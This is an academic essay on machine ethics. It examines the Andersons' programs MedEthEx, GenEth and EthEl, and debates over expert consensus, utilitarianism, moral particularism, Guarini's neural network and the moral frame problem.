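The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubt that people should build even these machines. They argue against the usual reasons for making artificial moral agents, which are robots that reason about moral questions without a person's immediate involvement. A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Nor does a machine need moral reasoning just because it could hurt someone, since the same would then be true of a toaster. They recommend making machines safe and restricting where they operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this poses no moral problem because the program only plays Go.

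Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree about the toaster but think safety is sometimes not enough. A machine that is merely safe won't push anyone into a river, but it won't rescue anyone either. When a robot nurse doesn't have enough medicine for everyone, it has to put some patients' safety ahead of others'. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses a pill. EthEl can weigh the harm of not taking the pill against the patient's autonomy, while a robot designed only for safety might try to make the patient take it.

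Formosa and Ryan also question how far people can restrict the settings in which machines work. Robbins compares a well-restricted AI to a dishwasher, which does its whole job inside a box. For self-driving cars, the equivalent would be special roads with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside those roads exposed to more dangerous human drivers, and that a person or an animal could still get onto the special roads.

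These replies make a good case for some ethical machines, but most of the examples are machines with one job. Formosa and Ryan distinguish domain-specific moral machines, which they think people can already build in simple forms, from general-purpose ones, which they consider further off. A car that has to choose whom to endanger doesn't also need to be able to advise a doctor.

However, a machine with one job, such as a commercial product, can still work in an open-ended setting where moral considerations from outside that job arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a car that will not start if the driver has drunk too much. A woman who has had a few drinks may need that car to escape a violent partner. They use the example to argue that designers often can't say in advance which uses of a technology are immoral. The example also shows that "driving" is a limited domain only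 if somebody has fixed which facts about the driver count.

In the paper with Poulsen, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas argues that narrow machines need less ethics than the Andersons suppose. In a limited domain, designers can always connect facts to actions directly, using rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", so only the designers need to know the ethical principles. The care robot partly supports this, since a table with 1,024 rows could produce the same behaviour, although the table would not contain a principle that people could inspect. Rosas thinks machines will need moral reasoning of their own once they can learn about any subject and move around freely. Erica Neely similarly argues that an artificial general intelligence would meet too many kinds of situation for a person to intervene in each one, and she finds it implausible that development will stop before machines reach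 general intelligence. Winfield disagrees that explicit ethical agents are inevitable, and wrote that the only ones in existence in 2019 were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

General-purpose assistants have since weakened the expectation that machines will stay in particular domains. A care-home resident can ask the same language model about her pills, her will and whether to forgive her brother, and nobody has fixed the options or the relevant duties in advance. In the interview, Michael Anderson doubted that deep learning had much to offer machine ethics, because it needs a lot of data and ethics has little. The assistants avoided that shortage by learning mostly from ordinary text instead of agreed ethical cases. People already ask them for moral advice, but this does not settle whether the advice is good.

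Many useful machines still have one purpose, and a company can confine an assistant to a single task, such as booking appointments. A defender of the Andersons' expectation could cite this, but people don't keep to the task. A patient who rings to cancel an appointment may mention that her husband has hidden her car keys, and an assistant that ignores this and cancels the appointment has still done something that matters morally. Susan Anderson's view that every action towards a person can be better or worse applies to that assistant as much as to EthEl. Her view implies that a machine that deals with people in every part of life needs guidance for all of it.

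## Whether there is an agreed right answer to learn from

A machine that learns as MedEthEx did needs someone to supply the right answers in every domain where it works. Suppose one ethicist would accept the infection patient's refusal and another would try again to change his mind. The first verdict makes the duty differences (−4, −4, 3) a positive example, and the second makes them a negative one. No rule can fit both verdicts, because it would have to both cover and exclude the same three numbers.

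In 2007 the Andersons avoided the problem of disagreement by assuming that bioethicists agreed about all 18 cases. GenEth's verdicts are also supposed to come from a consensus of ethicists, but the system can detect contradictions. The Andersons say it shows whether ethicists disagree because they see different features in a case, score the features differently or weigh them differently.

Disagreements about features are often easy to resolve. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, a patient doesn't want to take a mildly helpful medicine now, and the right choice is to leave him alone. A second patient, offered the same medicine, doesn't respond at all, and somebody should tell the overseer. The two cases had the same scores, so the ethicist added a feature for interaction with the patient, which was absent in the second case. But two ethicists might agree on every feature and score and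 still disagree about whether a man's religious conviction outweighs his life, and GenEth can locate that disagreement but can't settle it.

### How far the experts agree

In GenEth's 2014 test, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on each of the 28 questions, which Anderson and Anderson take as a sign of consensus. But some of those majorities were only three to two. The 17 answers against the program were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so five questions must have had one dissenter and six must have had two. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly and the project's own ethicist cast the deciding answer.

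The most disputed dilemma was refused treatment, on which the original claim rested. Anderson and Anderson explain that people are less likely to use an autonomous machine in such an ethically sensitive area anyway. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their original choice of medicine as the field where ethicists agreed most. As late as 2021, in the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson described refused treatment as a dilemma "where the ethics is clear".

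The disagreement doesn't show that any of the 18 answers is wrong. The ethicists read descriptions of patients, not scores, so they may have accepted the rule but disagreed about how much harm a patient faced or how free his decision was. Health workers who use MedEthEx could disagree in the same way.

A much larger study gives a better idea of how far bioethicists agree. Pierson and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 of them in the United States. A forum post about the results, *Survey*, gives these figures:

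| Practice | Bioethicists who think it permissible |
|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% |
| Selecting embryos on the basis of somewhat painful medical conditions | 82% |
| Clinicians assisting patients to die | 59% |
| Selecting embryos for non-medical traits such as eye colour or height | 22% |

The 824 were 48 per cent of the 1,713 people contacted, according to the post, so the views of the other half are unknown.

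The Andersons could fairly reply that surveys of bioethicists ask about hard questions, not settled ones such as whether a nurse may steal from her patients. Their paper *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* compares ethics to the news, in which disasters overshadow happier stories. People discuss difficult issues more than resolved ones, so ethics seems to have less consensus than it does.

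But the survey also shows how unclear the word "consensus" is. The share of bioethicists who accept abortion, 87 per cent, is about the same as the share of answers that matched GenEth's, 88 per cent. If that is enough for consensus, American bioethicists have reached it on abortion, which the Andersons gave as an example of an issue experts had not resolved. If three ethicists out of five are enough, they have very nearly reached it on assisted dying too. If consensus requires unanimity, there was none on 11 of the 28 questions in the Andersons' own test.

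### The Andersons' defence

The Andersons accept that ethicists disagree on some questions. They argue that this disagreement doesn't make all answers equally right, that people agree more about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another, and that machines should not make decisions on questions where ethicists disagree.

The Andersons direct their point about right answers at relativists, who hold that an action is right if a society, or an individual, approves of it. On that view nobody could criticise a society that approved of slavery. The Andersons think ethicists should keep working on questions such as abortion, by showing that one position follows from principles they all accept or fits better with their other beliefs. This is a good reply to relativism, but it is little help in training a program, because a correct answer that nobody can yet identify can't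 serve as a training example.

People might plausibly agree more about machines because many disputes about human behaviour concern how much people may favour themselves, their families or their own convictions. A care robot has no family or convictions, and hardly anyone thinks that its need for a full battery competes seriously with the needs of a resident in distress. The 2014 results fit this explanation, since the most disputed dilemma was the one about a human health worker. But there were only four dilemmas, and they differed in other ways too.

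The explanation also fails when a machine has to choose between people. If a rescue robot can reach only one of two casualties, ethicists who disagree about which one a human rescuer should save will disagree about the robot too. The 2021 interviewers mentioned an MIT experiment in which people from different cultures reacted differently to such dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

The last proposal is that machines should stay out of disputes. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus "at present", which leaves room for a later one. In their paper on healthcare agents, they go further and say it would be unwise to let autonomous machines work at all in a domain where ethicists can't reach a consensus. The proposal suits a company that can choose which products to make. It also prevents a machine from imposing one side's answer on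 everyone it serves.

### Susan Anderson and driverless cars

Susan and Michael Anderson had long held that machines should not act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, partly because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the considerations. By 2021 Susan Anderson had changed her mind about driverless cars, which she described in the interview with Anderson and colleagues as a very different case.

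She argued that everyone agrees causing the least harm is a central ethical concern, and that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who are often tired, distracted or impaired. But the public was wary, largely because a driverless car had killed someone in Arizona. She therefore proposed asking the public what the cars should do when somebody might die, publishing the results and adopting the majority's view, probably separately for each society. She said discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad had persuaded her that public opinion had a legitimate place in these decisions.

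If she is right about the number of deaths, this is a strong argument for allowing the cars. Keeping them off the road until ethicists agree about rare dilemmas would leave people exposed to human drivers. But her proposal replaces expert agreement with a majority vote, so a car might have to behave differently after crossing a border.

She considered the proposal consistent with the older view, because people would still make the life-and-death decisions by giving the cars rules to follow. But by that reasoning, no machine that follows rules supplied by people ever makes a life-and-death decision, and the older view would not have ruled out any of the machines the Andersons wanted to build.

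### When a machine has to leave a question alone

In an open-ended setting, nobody has marked the disputed questions in advance, so a machine has to recognise them. MedEthEx can't do this. It gives an answer in all 18 cases and never indicates that ethicists might be divided.

As a possible remedy, Anderson and Anderson mention attaching a degree of certainty to each clause of a rule, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A machine could then refer a question to a person when the certainty was low. However, a small panel can easily miss a dispute. If 87 per cent of bioethicists think abortion permissible, five picked at random will all say so about half the time, since 0.87<sup>5</sup> is roughly 0.5. The panel also won't have considered kinds of cases that nobody anticipated.

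A machine that recognises a dispute may still be unable to stay neutral. In Anderson and Anderson's scenario, the robot EthEl reminds a resident to take his medicine while he is busy talking. He puts it off, and the robot accepts this at first. Later, when more delay would soon leave him in a lot of pain, he ignores a second reminder and the robot tells a nurse.

Suppose instead that the resident is clear-headed and tells the robot that he has stopped taking his heart tablets for good. He has thought about it for months, doesn't want to live much longer, and asks the robot not to tell the staff.

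In Anderson and Anderson's numerical illustration of refused medicine, notifying a nurse scores +1 for minimising harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. Notifying is therefore two points better on harm and two points worse on autonomy. Under GenEth's rule for medicine reminders, notifying is preferable whenever it is at least one point better on harm, so the robot should tell the nurse. Under the MedEthEx rule, if notifying is substituted for trying again to change the patient's mind, a fully autonomous refusal stands no matter how much harm will follow, so the robot should keep quiet. Ethicists might well disagree too, over whether the staff are entitled to know and whether a wish to die casts doubt on the man's freedom to decide.

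The Andersons' policy is to leave such a question to a person. The obvious person is the nurse, but asking her would reveal what the resident wanted kept from her. If the robot says nothing while it waits for guidance, it does what the resident asked, and he may die. Either way, the robot has in effect chosen one of the two disputed options.

The robot could avoid this problem by consulting an ethicist elsewhere without naming the resident, if one is available in time. Better still, the home could decide in advance that the robot will report missed heart tablets, and tell residents so before they move in. That would be a good solution for disputes that somebody had foreseen, but for others the machine would need a defensible default, and ethicists may disagree about that too.

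Withdrawing the robot from medicine reminders altogether because of one man's request would not be neutral either, since every other resident would lose the reminders. This is also one of the areas where Anderson and Anderson found the consensus particularly clear.

### The utilitarian objection

A more basic objection, from utilitarians, is that the Andersons took sides against utilitarianism before they collected any verdicts. Anderson and Anderson say that theories with a single absolute duty, such as utilitarianism, "have been shown to have exceptions", and they prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows exceptions they consider necessary. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock reply that this may beg the question. People make exceptions to utilitarianism in everyday life, but utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether those exceptions are justified.

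Lucas and Comstock defend a version of utilitarianism in which an action is right if it can be expected to produce enough happiness, even if another action would produce more. They imagine a machine, HedonMed, that works this way. When it lacks time or information, it falls back on familiar rules of thumb, such as taking the medicine the doctor prescribes. Otherwise it calculates, and it may override a patient's autonomy on the rare occasions when the patient's welfare requires it.

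Lucas and Comstock say that their theory gives the same verdict as Ross's about when a robot should override an elderly patient's autonomy. The theories could still disagree about the infection patient. A second conversation would burden him little and might save his life, so a utilitarian could easily favour trying again. MedEthEx learned not to try again, and that verdict also decides every other case of a fully autonomous refusal. A utilitarian teacher could therefore have produced a very different rule.

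The Andersons have a partial reply. They acknowledge that fixing the duties and scales in advance biased their earlier program towards those choices. With GenEth, an ethicist who thinks that only net good matters could enter it as the only feature, and the program would learn to prefer whichever action produced more of it. In 2021, Michael Anderson made the related point that utilitarians might argue that net good is the only relevant feature, but that a longer list may be needed to show the reasoning behind a decision.

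This makes the program's format neutral between the theories, but people must still supply the verdicts. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' normative commitments predict their views on particular issues. A panel with more utilitarians would probably give different answers, so whoever chooses the panel partly decides which theory the verdicts favor.

Utilitarians face this difficulty too. Lucas and Comstock openly assume that consequences determine what is right, and they concede that HedonMed would begin with the same expert intuitions as EthEl, asking where else anyone could begin. They differ from the Andersons mainly in allowing HedonMed's calculations to eventually overturn those intuitions, whereas the Andersons revise their rule until it fits them.

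HedonMed's independence is limited, though. If it predicts that everyone will find a recommendation so inhumane that they will switch it off, it has a decisive reason not to make that recommendation. Lucas and Comstock hope it would win people over gradually. Until then, users would get answers chosen partly because they were acceptable, and would not know when its calculations favored a different answer.

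### Agreement and correctness

Experts can agree and be wrong. In the 1950s most American doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and few ethicists would now defend the practice. A program that learned from those doctors would have learned to deceive patients, and it would have scored well when tested against other doctors of the time. GenEth's test has the same limitation, because it measures whether the program agrees with ethicists and can't reveal a mistake they share.

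Agreement is still some evidence of correctness, especially when well-informed people with nothing to gain independently reach the same verdict. Rawls set similar conditions for the judgments he wanted philosophers to use. Agreement is weaker evidence when the experts share a background or outlook that could lead them all to the same mistake. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the surveyed bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion and less likely to support paying organ donors. The bioethicists may be right, since they have spent longer on these questions, but a program that learned from the public would learn different answers.

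GenEth has one check that doesn't depend on counting experts. It detects contradictory verdicts, even if everyone accepts them. A doctor in the 1950s who told patients about heart disease but not about cancer would have had to explain the difference. He might have answered that cancer patients lose hope, and the program would have added loss of hope as a new feature and continued to recommend lying to cancer patients.

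## Whether a list of duties can describe any case

Loss of hope would have been one more entry on the program's list of duties. The argument for a general ethical machine depends on two assumptions, that a finite list of such entries can describe any case and that a machine can find the duty scores for itself. Either assumption could fail without the other. A machine can go wrong if it has a complete list but can't tell when a duty is at stake, or if it observes something relevant that its list doesn't cover.

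Philosophers use the term codifiability when they discuss whether a list of duties can describe any case. Morality is codifiable if someone could turn a good person's knowledge of how to act into rules that give the right answer when people apply them mechanically. Generalists hold that morality is best understood in terms of principles. Moral particularists hold that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, so sound moral judgment need not rest on principles.

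### McDowell on kindness without a code

The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that what a virtuous person knows cannot be codified. He begins with a kind person, who reliably sees when somebody needs help and when they would rather be left alone. McDowell counts this reliability as a kind of knowledge because it is no accident. If a code could capture that knowledge, anyone who had the code and the facts could deduce what kindness requires.

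McDowell then denies that anyone could write such a code. However carefully someone wrote it, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck the kind person as wrong. The kind person need not have changed their mind, because no formula had captured what they knew. McDowell follows Aristotle, who said that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

McDowell argues that judgments without a rule behind them need not be arbitrary. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding two. Any finite run of numbers fits many different rules, and any formula the teacher offers still has to be understood and applied. People continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell thinks that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, it is no defect in ethics to depend on it too.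 For McDowell, a good person knows what to do by being someone "who sees situations in a certain distinctive way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016).

The argument depends mainly on the claim that every code will eventually go wrong. McDowell bases this claim on real experience, but nobody has tried every possible code. Seeing the answer without consulting a rule also doesn't show that there is no rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, even if rules govern grammar. The point about the pupil is also a doubtful objection to machine ethics, because it applies to addition as much as to kindness, and computers add correctly.

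### A reason that changes sides

Ross doubted that any general rule settled which duty takes priority, but he thought each duty always counted on the same side. Jonathan Dancy, who has done most to develop particularism, also rejects this second idea.

His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration that is a reason for an action in one case may be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a funny remark. In a care home, the fact that a joke is funny can be a reason to tell it. But if a resident has just fallen and the joke is about her, its being funny is a reason to keep quiet, because the funnier it is, the more people will laugh at her.

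Dancy then distinguishes a reason from the conditions that affect whether it counts and how strongly. A receptive audience enables a joke's funniness to be a reason for telling it, a gloomy mood can strengthen that reason, and offensiveness can cancel it. Without this distinction, a critic could say that the real reason was "funny and harmless", and that this fuller reason always counts in favor of telling the joke.

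Under a principle of Ross's kind, some feature counts the same way wherever it occurs. If features can count for an action in one case and against it in another, nothing about the nature of reasons guarantees that any such principle is true. Dancy allows that some features may in fact always count the same way, but he thinks principles would then be "cosmic accidents", and that moral thought does not depend on having them.

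### Exceptions that follow a rule

Generalists can accept the joke example and still reject the conclusion. Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen have pointed out that a feature may switch between counting for and against an action in a regular way. "A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, unless the joke humiliates somebody" is a principle that predicts the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure in the view of Immanuel Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when the moral law permits it and counts for nothing otherwise.

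The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar exchange about killing an attacker to save one's own life. A defender of principles replaces "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". The amended principle gives the right verdict, but the particularist won't accept that it is what makes the killing permissible. This objection matters to a philosopher who wants to know why an action is right, but the builders of a machine could concede it and use the principle anyway.

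The Andersons would have more trouble if the exceptions never ended. Dancy gives an example, which Jun Kyung You retells in *Moral Artifacts*. A driver has injured a woman, and he visits her in hospital and pays for special care. People approve. They would not approve if he were doing it to seduce her away from her partner, or to stop her suing him. But the people who approved of the first driver never considered whether he was planning a seduction, so the absence of such a plan was not one of their reasons. An ethicist who entered his case into a learning program would list the harm he had done and the amends he was making, and the program would then recommend the same visits to a driver who was planning a seduction.

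McKeever and Ridge argue that the exceptions must be finite in number. People with practical wisdom judge well in a full range of new circumstances. McKeever and Ridge think this is possible only if finitely many considerations can be reasons and finitely many conditions affect them in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other subjects without principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in completely new circumstances. Tsu, in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, objects that there may be very many potentially relevant features, or even infinitely many.

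The generalists are right that holism does not establish particularism, but their own conclusion is of limited use to an engineer, because a complete code could exist without anyone being able to find it. Both sides usually accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If so, an enormous table could in principle pair every possible situation with the right verdict. Nobody could write out the whole table, and neither side counts its rows as moral principles, since they would contain so much irrelevant detail.

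### What the Andersons' clauses can express

The rule in MedEthEx already allows duties to interact, since under it no amount of harm justifies challenging a patient's fully autonomous refusal. A particularist might say that full autonomy stops the harm from being a reason to challenge the refusal, whereas Ross would say that autonomy outweighs the harm. The rule is compatible with both descriptions.

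But the clauses only set minimums, so doing better on a duty can never count against an option. GenEth has the same restriction because Anderson and Anderson give each feature a single duty, either to minimise or to maximise it.

Suppose an ethicist uses GenEth to teach a care robot when to joke. On the wet afternoon, joking scores 1 for humour and silence scores −1. Joking is right, with a duty difference of 2 in its favour. After the resident's fall, the scores are the same as before, but silence is right. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist adds humiliation as a feature, with a duty to minimise it. A rule that puts avoiding humiliation ahead of humour now fits both cases.

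It fits them by counting humour in the joke's favour and letting humiliation outweigh it. Suppose the robot must choose between a witty remark about the fall, which scores 1 for humour, and a feeble one, which scores −1. If both score the same on humiliation, the witty remark wins by the same 2 points that decided the wet afternoon, although it is crueller. The ethicist can avoid this by scoring the witty remark as more humiliating, because it will get a bigger laugh. That is sensible, but the ethicist has then worked out how humour and humiliation interact before giving the program any numbers.

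The Andersons could use this to defend their list. Being funny is a non-moral fact about a remark, whereas their duties are moral concepts. Some philosophers who sympathise with particularism accept that an action's being just always counts in its favour, though Dancy disputes even principles of this sort. So a duty might always count in the same direction, even if a fact that bears on it counts for an action in one case and against it in another. A joke would score well on beneficence when it cheers people up and badly on nonmaleficence when it hurts someone.

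The duties could become empty. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, a book chapter from 2023, gives the example of "murder is always wrong". If "murder" means wrongful killing, the claim is true but uninformative. A duty to avoid harm would be just as uninformative if "harm" meant any harm that matters in the circumstances. Adding a duty to do whatever the situation calls for would make any list cover every case, but whoever supplied the scores would then have to do all the moral thinking.

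### Guarini's network

Critics asked Dancy how anybody could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between a network's simple units until its outputs match a set of examples, and nobody has to give it a moral rule.

Marcello Guarini examined the suggestion by building a small network that labels actions permissible or impermissible. He describes it in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013). In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most of the descriptions add motives, consequences or both. For example, killing to make money is impermissible, and so is taking revenge by allowing someone to die. Killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent is permissible when it saves many innocent lives.

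The network receives a case one phrase at a time and stores its earlier results in a kind of working memory. Its 18-item vocabulary consists of two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained one version on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Training went much better when the network had to classify the case after each phrase than when it did so only at the end.

Some of the cases came from an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up in hospital connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape was similar enough to be permissible too. Some of her opponents reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to give verdicts that fit their view. The training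 cases included four in which allowing someone to die brought freedom from an imposed burden, all labelled permissible, and four in which killing brought the same freedom, all labelled impermissible. The network then gave the corresponding verdicts in all 66 test cases of these two kinds.

So far this favours Dancy, since the network extended its verdicts to new cases without being given a moral principle. But Guarini then tested how individual features affected the output. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When a meaningless item replaced the killing and the only consequence was freedom from a burden, it classified the action as permissible. Killing therefore seemed to count against an action and freedom from a burden in favour of it.

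The network's internal activity supported this reading. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape a burden that would keep her in bed for nine months. The network classified the killing as impermissible, but its internal representation of the case was more like those of the permissible cases than those of the impermissible ones. Guarini explains this by supposing that the considerations in Jill's favour still carried weight, although they were outweighed. He concludes that standards in which each feature always counts in the same direction, but with varying weight, describe the network better than thoroughgoing holism does.

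This is evidence about one network and only weak evidence about morality. If killing always counted against an action in the verdicts used for training, a network that learned them well would count it that way too. Guarini had also chosen the 18 items in advance, so the network received Jill's motive of revenge as an input and did not have to infer it.

Guarini argues for principles on the ground that the network can't use reasons to question its training. Suppose a woman thinks it permissible to disconnect the violinist but not to have an abortion after rape, and then comes to see the two cases as alike. To be coherent, she must change one of her verdicts or point to a difference that justifies both. If she says that only abortion involves killing, she is relying on the principle that killing counts against an action. The network can't state a reason like this, to itself or to anyone else.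 In earlier work, Guarini argued that building a machine that can't question its training in this way assumes that its designer made no moral or engineering mistakes.

The principle that killing counts against an action supports the idea of a list of duties, but it gives much less support to a decision principle like the Andersons', which settles what to do when the duties conflict.

Guarini also thinks that a useful standard must be short and simple enough for people to reason with, which *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls "surveyable". This is difficult because one feature can affect another in different ways. Guarini suggests that planning makes a killing worse if a bank robber plans to shoot unresisting tellers, but may make killing less bad if soldiers in a war of self-defence plan carefully to stay within the laws of war. If the list of such conditions became too long,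 a true principle might exist that nobody could use. A machine could store a much longer list than a person, but people could no longer read and check the principle, and being able to do so was one of the Andersons' main reasons for wanting principles.

### A list that can grow

The Andersons never claimed that their first list was complete, and GenEth lets ethicists extend it. This is a good answer to any single counterexample. Ethicists can add humiliation in response to the case of the resident who fell over, and the visitor's motives in response to the hospital visits.

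Adding a duty whenever a case requires one does not answer the particularist, who expects to keep finding such cases. A list extended this way will fit every case entered so far, whether or not the additions ever stop. A decline in additions as more cases are entered would be better evidence. In Anderson and Anderson's driving example, the first of the six cases introduced three features, the third introduced two more and the last three added none, although the fourth required wider scales.

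A generalist would hope for that pattern, but six cases of a single dilemma are far too few to show that it would continue. A serious test would take hundreds of cases from many parts of life, chosen by people who had not seen the list, and count how many required a new feature.

As the list grows, someone also has to recheck the earlier cases. When the third driver's case introduced the speed limit and imminent harm, the two earlier drivers scored 0 on both, which is harmless if they were keeping to the limit and endangering nobody. Even with a complete list, the system would still have to learn how the features interact. Thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and any of these combinations might matter in a way that its members do not separately.

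The list gains a new duty only after somebody has noticed a mistake. The program can't detect that a silent, red-faced woman on a dining-room floor is humiliated.

### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty for programs that use logic to reason about actions. If a robot moves a cup, the cup's position changes and almost everything else stays the same. A programmer who has to state separately that the cup's colour, the walls and the weather have not changed will never finish. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how a thinking system can find the facts that bear on what it is doing without examining everything it knows. This broader question is also called the relevance problem.

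Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of them so that it can ignore them.

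In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (2009) argue that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles can't capture the whole of morality, and that people don't need such principles to master it. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules that a programmer could write. This approach has persistently failed to solve the frame problem, yet people usually pick out what is relevant without difficulty.

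The frame problem is better evidence for the second of these conclusions than for the first. If people recognise what is relevant without following rules, they can probably be morally competent without them too. It doesn't follow that no set of rules would match their judgments, just as a speaker's ignorance of grammar doesn't show that the language has none. But even the second conclusion is awkward for the Andersons' method, because their program learns from the scores people give to cases. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the skill that produces those scores may not consist of rules that anyone could extract and give to a machine.

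Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, who interviewed the Andersons in 2021, raised what they called the moral frame problem, which is how to recognise the morally relevant facts of an unrestricted situation without examining every fact. They asked whether a finite set of principles could enable a machine to recognise every situation that calls for ethical analysis and identify its relevant features. Adding criteria for when to apply the principles might not help, because those criteria would also be finite and might miss cases too.

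### Noticing that a refusal is not free

In MedEthEx, people solved this problem at both ends. The designers chose the questions, and the health worker found the facts to answer them.

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old widow refuses an operation to replace a failing heart valve. She will probably die within two years if she doesn't have it, but could live well for many more if she does. She is clear-headed, describes the risks accurately and says she has had a good life. Her daughter has come with her and agrees that the decision is her mother's.

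If the doctor reports that the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, her case has the same scores as the infection patient's, so MedEthEx recommends accepting her decision.

But the doctor may have noticed other things. A month ago the widow told a nurse that she was looking forward to the operation. She has asked twice how soon afterwards she could lift a small child. She looks at her daughter before answering questions, and her daughter has mentioned starting a new job. The doctor suspects that the family depends on the widow to look after a grandchild and has made her feel that she can't take three months off. The doctor talks to her alone and finds that this is true.

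The refusal now counts as less than fully autonomous because pressure from other people led to it, so accepting it now scores only +1 on autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again are (4, 4, −2), which satisfy the rule's clause about harm, and MedEthEx recommends trying again. The program did its part correctly both times, but the doctor did the hard step of noticing the pressure.

None of the clues is morally significant by itself. Patients often change their minds, and grandparents often ask about lifting children. A daughter's presence might even be a reason to trust the refusal, if she is helping her mother understand the choice. Her presence becomes a reason to doubt it once the doctor learns what she stands to lose.

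A checklist would help. MedEthEx already asks about outside pressure, and a hospital could require doctors to see every patient alone. That might well have been enough for the widow. But the next patient may refuse treatment for a reason that isn't in her medical record, such as believing she can't afford to be ill after a man on the telephone persuaded her to send him her savings.

Searching every combination of facts is impractical. If a machine has 1,000 facts about a patient and the clue lies in some combination of three, it has about 166 million combinations to consider. Doctors evidently don't search this way, and a machine can't use the Andersons' rule to decide where to look. Their later care robot does work out its own scores, but only from ten yes-or-no facts that its designers selected. Language models may be able to recognize some of these clues, since they learn from text about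 many kinds of situations instead of relying on a list of questions.

### The Andersons' replies

Susan Anderson held, as part of her reply to the moral frame problem, that a machine's principle should govern all its actions, even trivial ones. On this view, a machine never has to decide whether a situation is an ethical one. Anderson and colleagues report that she thinks people who disagree tend to assume that ethical dilemmas must involve significant harm.

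A robot that ranks every action can't overlook a moral question by classifying it as housekeeping, but it can still rank its actions using the wrong scores. Everyone treating the widow knew that her refusal raised an ethical question, but the doctor could still have missed the pressure on her and entered the wrong number for autonomy.

The reply also assumes that the right action is among those the machine ranks. Talking to the widow alone was the best first step, but MedEthEx's only options are accepting her refusal and trying again. In an open-ended setting, a machine would have to generate that option itself. Applying the principle to every action also requires more recognition, since the machine needs scores for fetching a drink or closing a door as well as for giving medicine.

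Michael Anderson replied differently, saying that the problem affects every agent that acts on its own, including humans. He said that agents with finite abilities are bound to make mistakes, and he hoped they would learn from them. He also thought that the set of ethically relevant features is probably finite.

The comparison with people is fair, and nobody should reject a machine for occasionally missing something that a good doctor would also miss. But neither can learn from a mistake that nobody discovers. If the doctor accepts the widow's refusal and she dies, her file will record an informed choice that her doctor respected, and a program trained on that file would learn that accepting her refusal was right.

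If his point about finiteness is correct, the list of features does not go on for ever, as some think it must. But the point doesn't show that the list is short, that anyone knows what is on it or that a machine can detect the features. A shorter list of duties does not reduce the number of facts that can bear on them. A utilitarian's list has one duty and needs no additions, but a utilitarian machine would still have to find out that the widow wanted the operation, that her daughter was relying on her and that a childminder might solve the problem.

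### Moor on common sense

Moor considered several objections to ethical robots in 2007, and he thought that the robots' lack of common sense was "probably the most serious". Ethics often depends on common-sense knowledge, and computers at the time had little of it. They worked best in well-defined domains and not very well in open environments.

He thought that a robot might manage without empathy if it had a theory of human needs that included behaviour to watch for. A machine with such a theory might infer that a patient who keeps looking at her daughter before answering may be under pressure. But it would need common sense to apply the theory, because the patient may instead be deaf and relying on her daughter to repeat the questions.

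Moor classed this objection as epistemological, meaning it concerns what robots know. That makes it less final than an objection to what robots are, since a machine can acquire knowledge. He pointed out that robots were already improving, citing autonomous cars that could cross deserts and drive through mountain tunnels. He also thought a robot without common sense might do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

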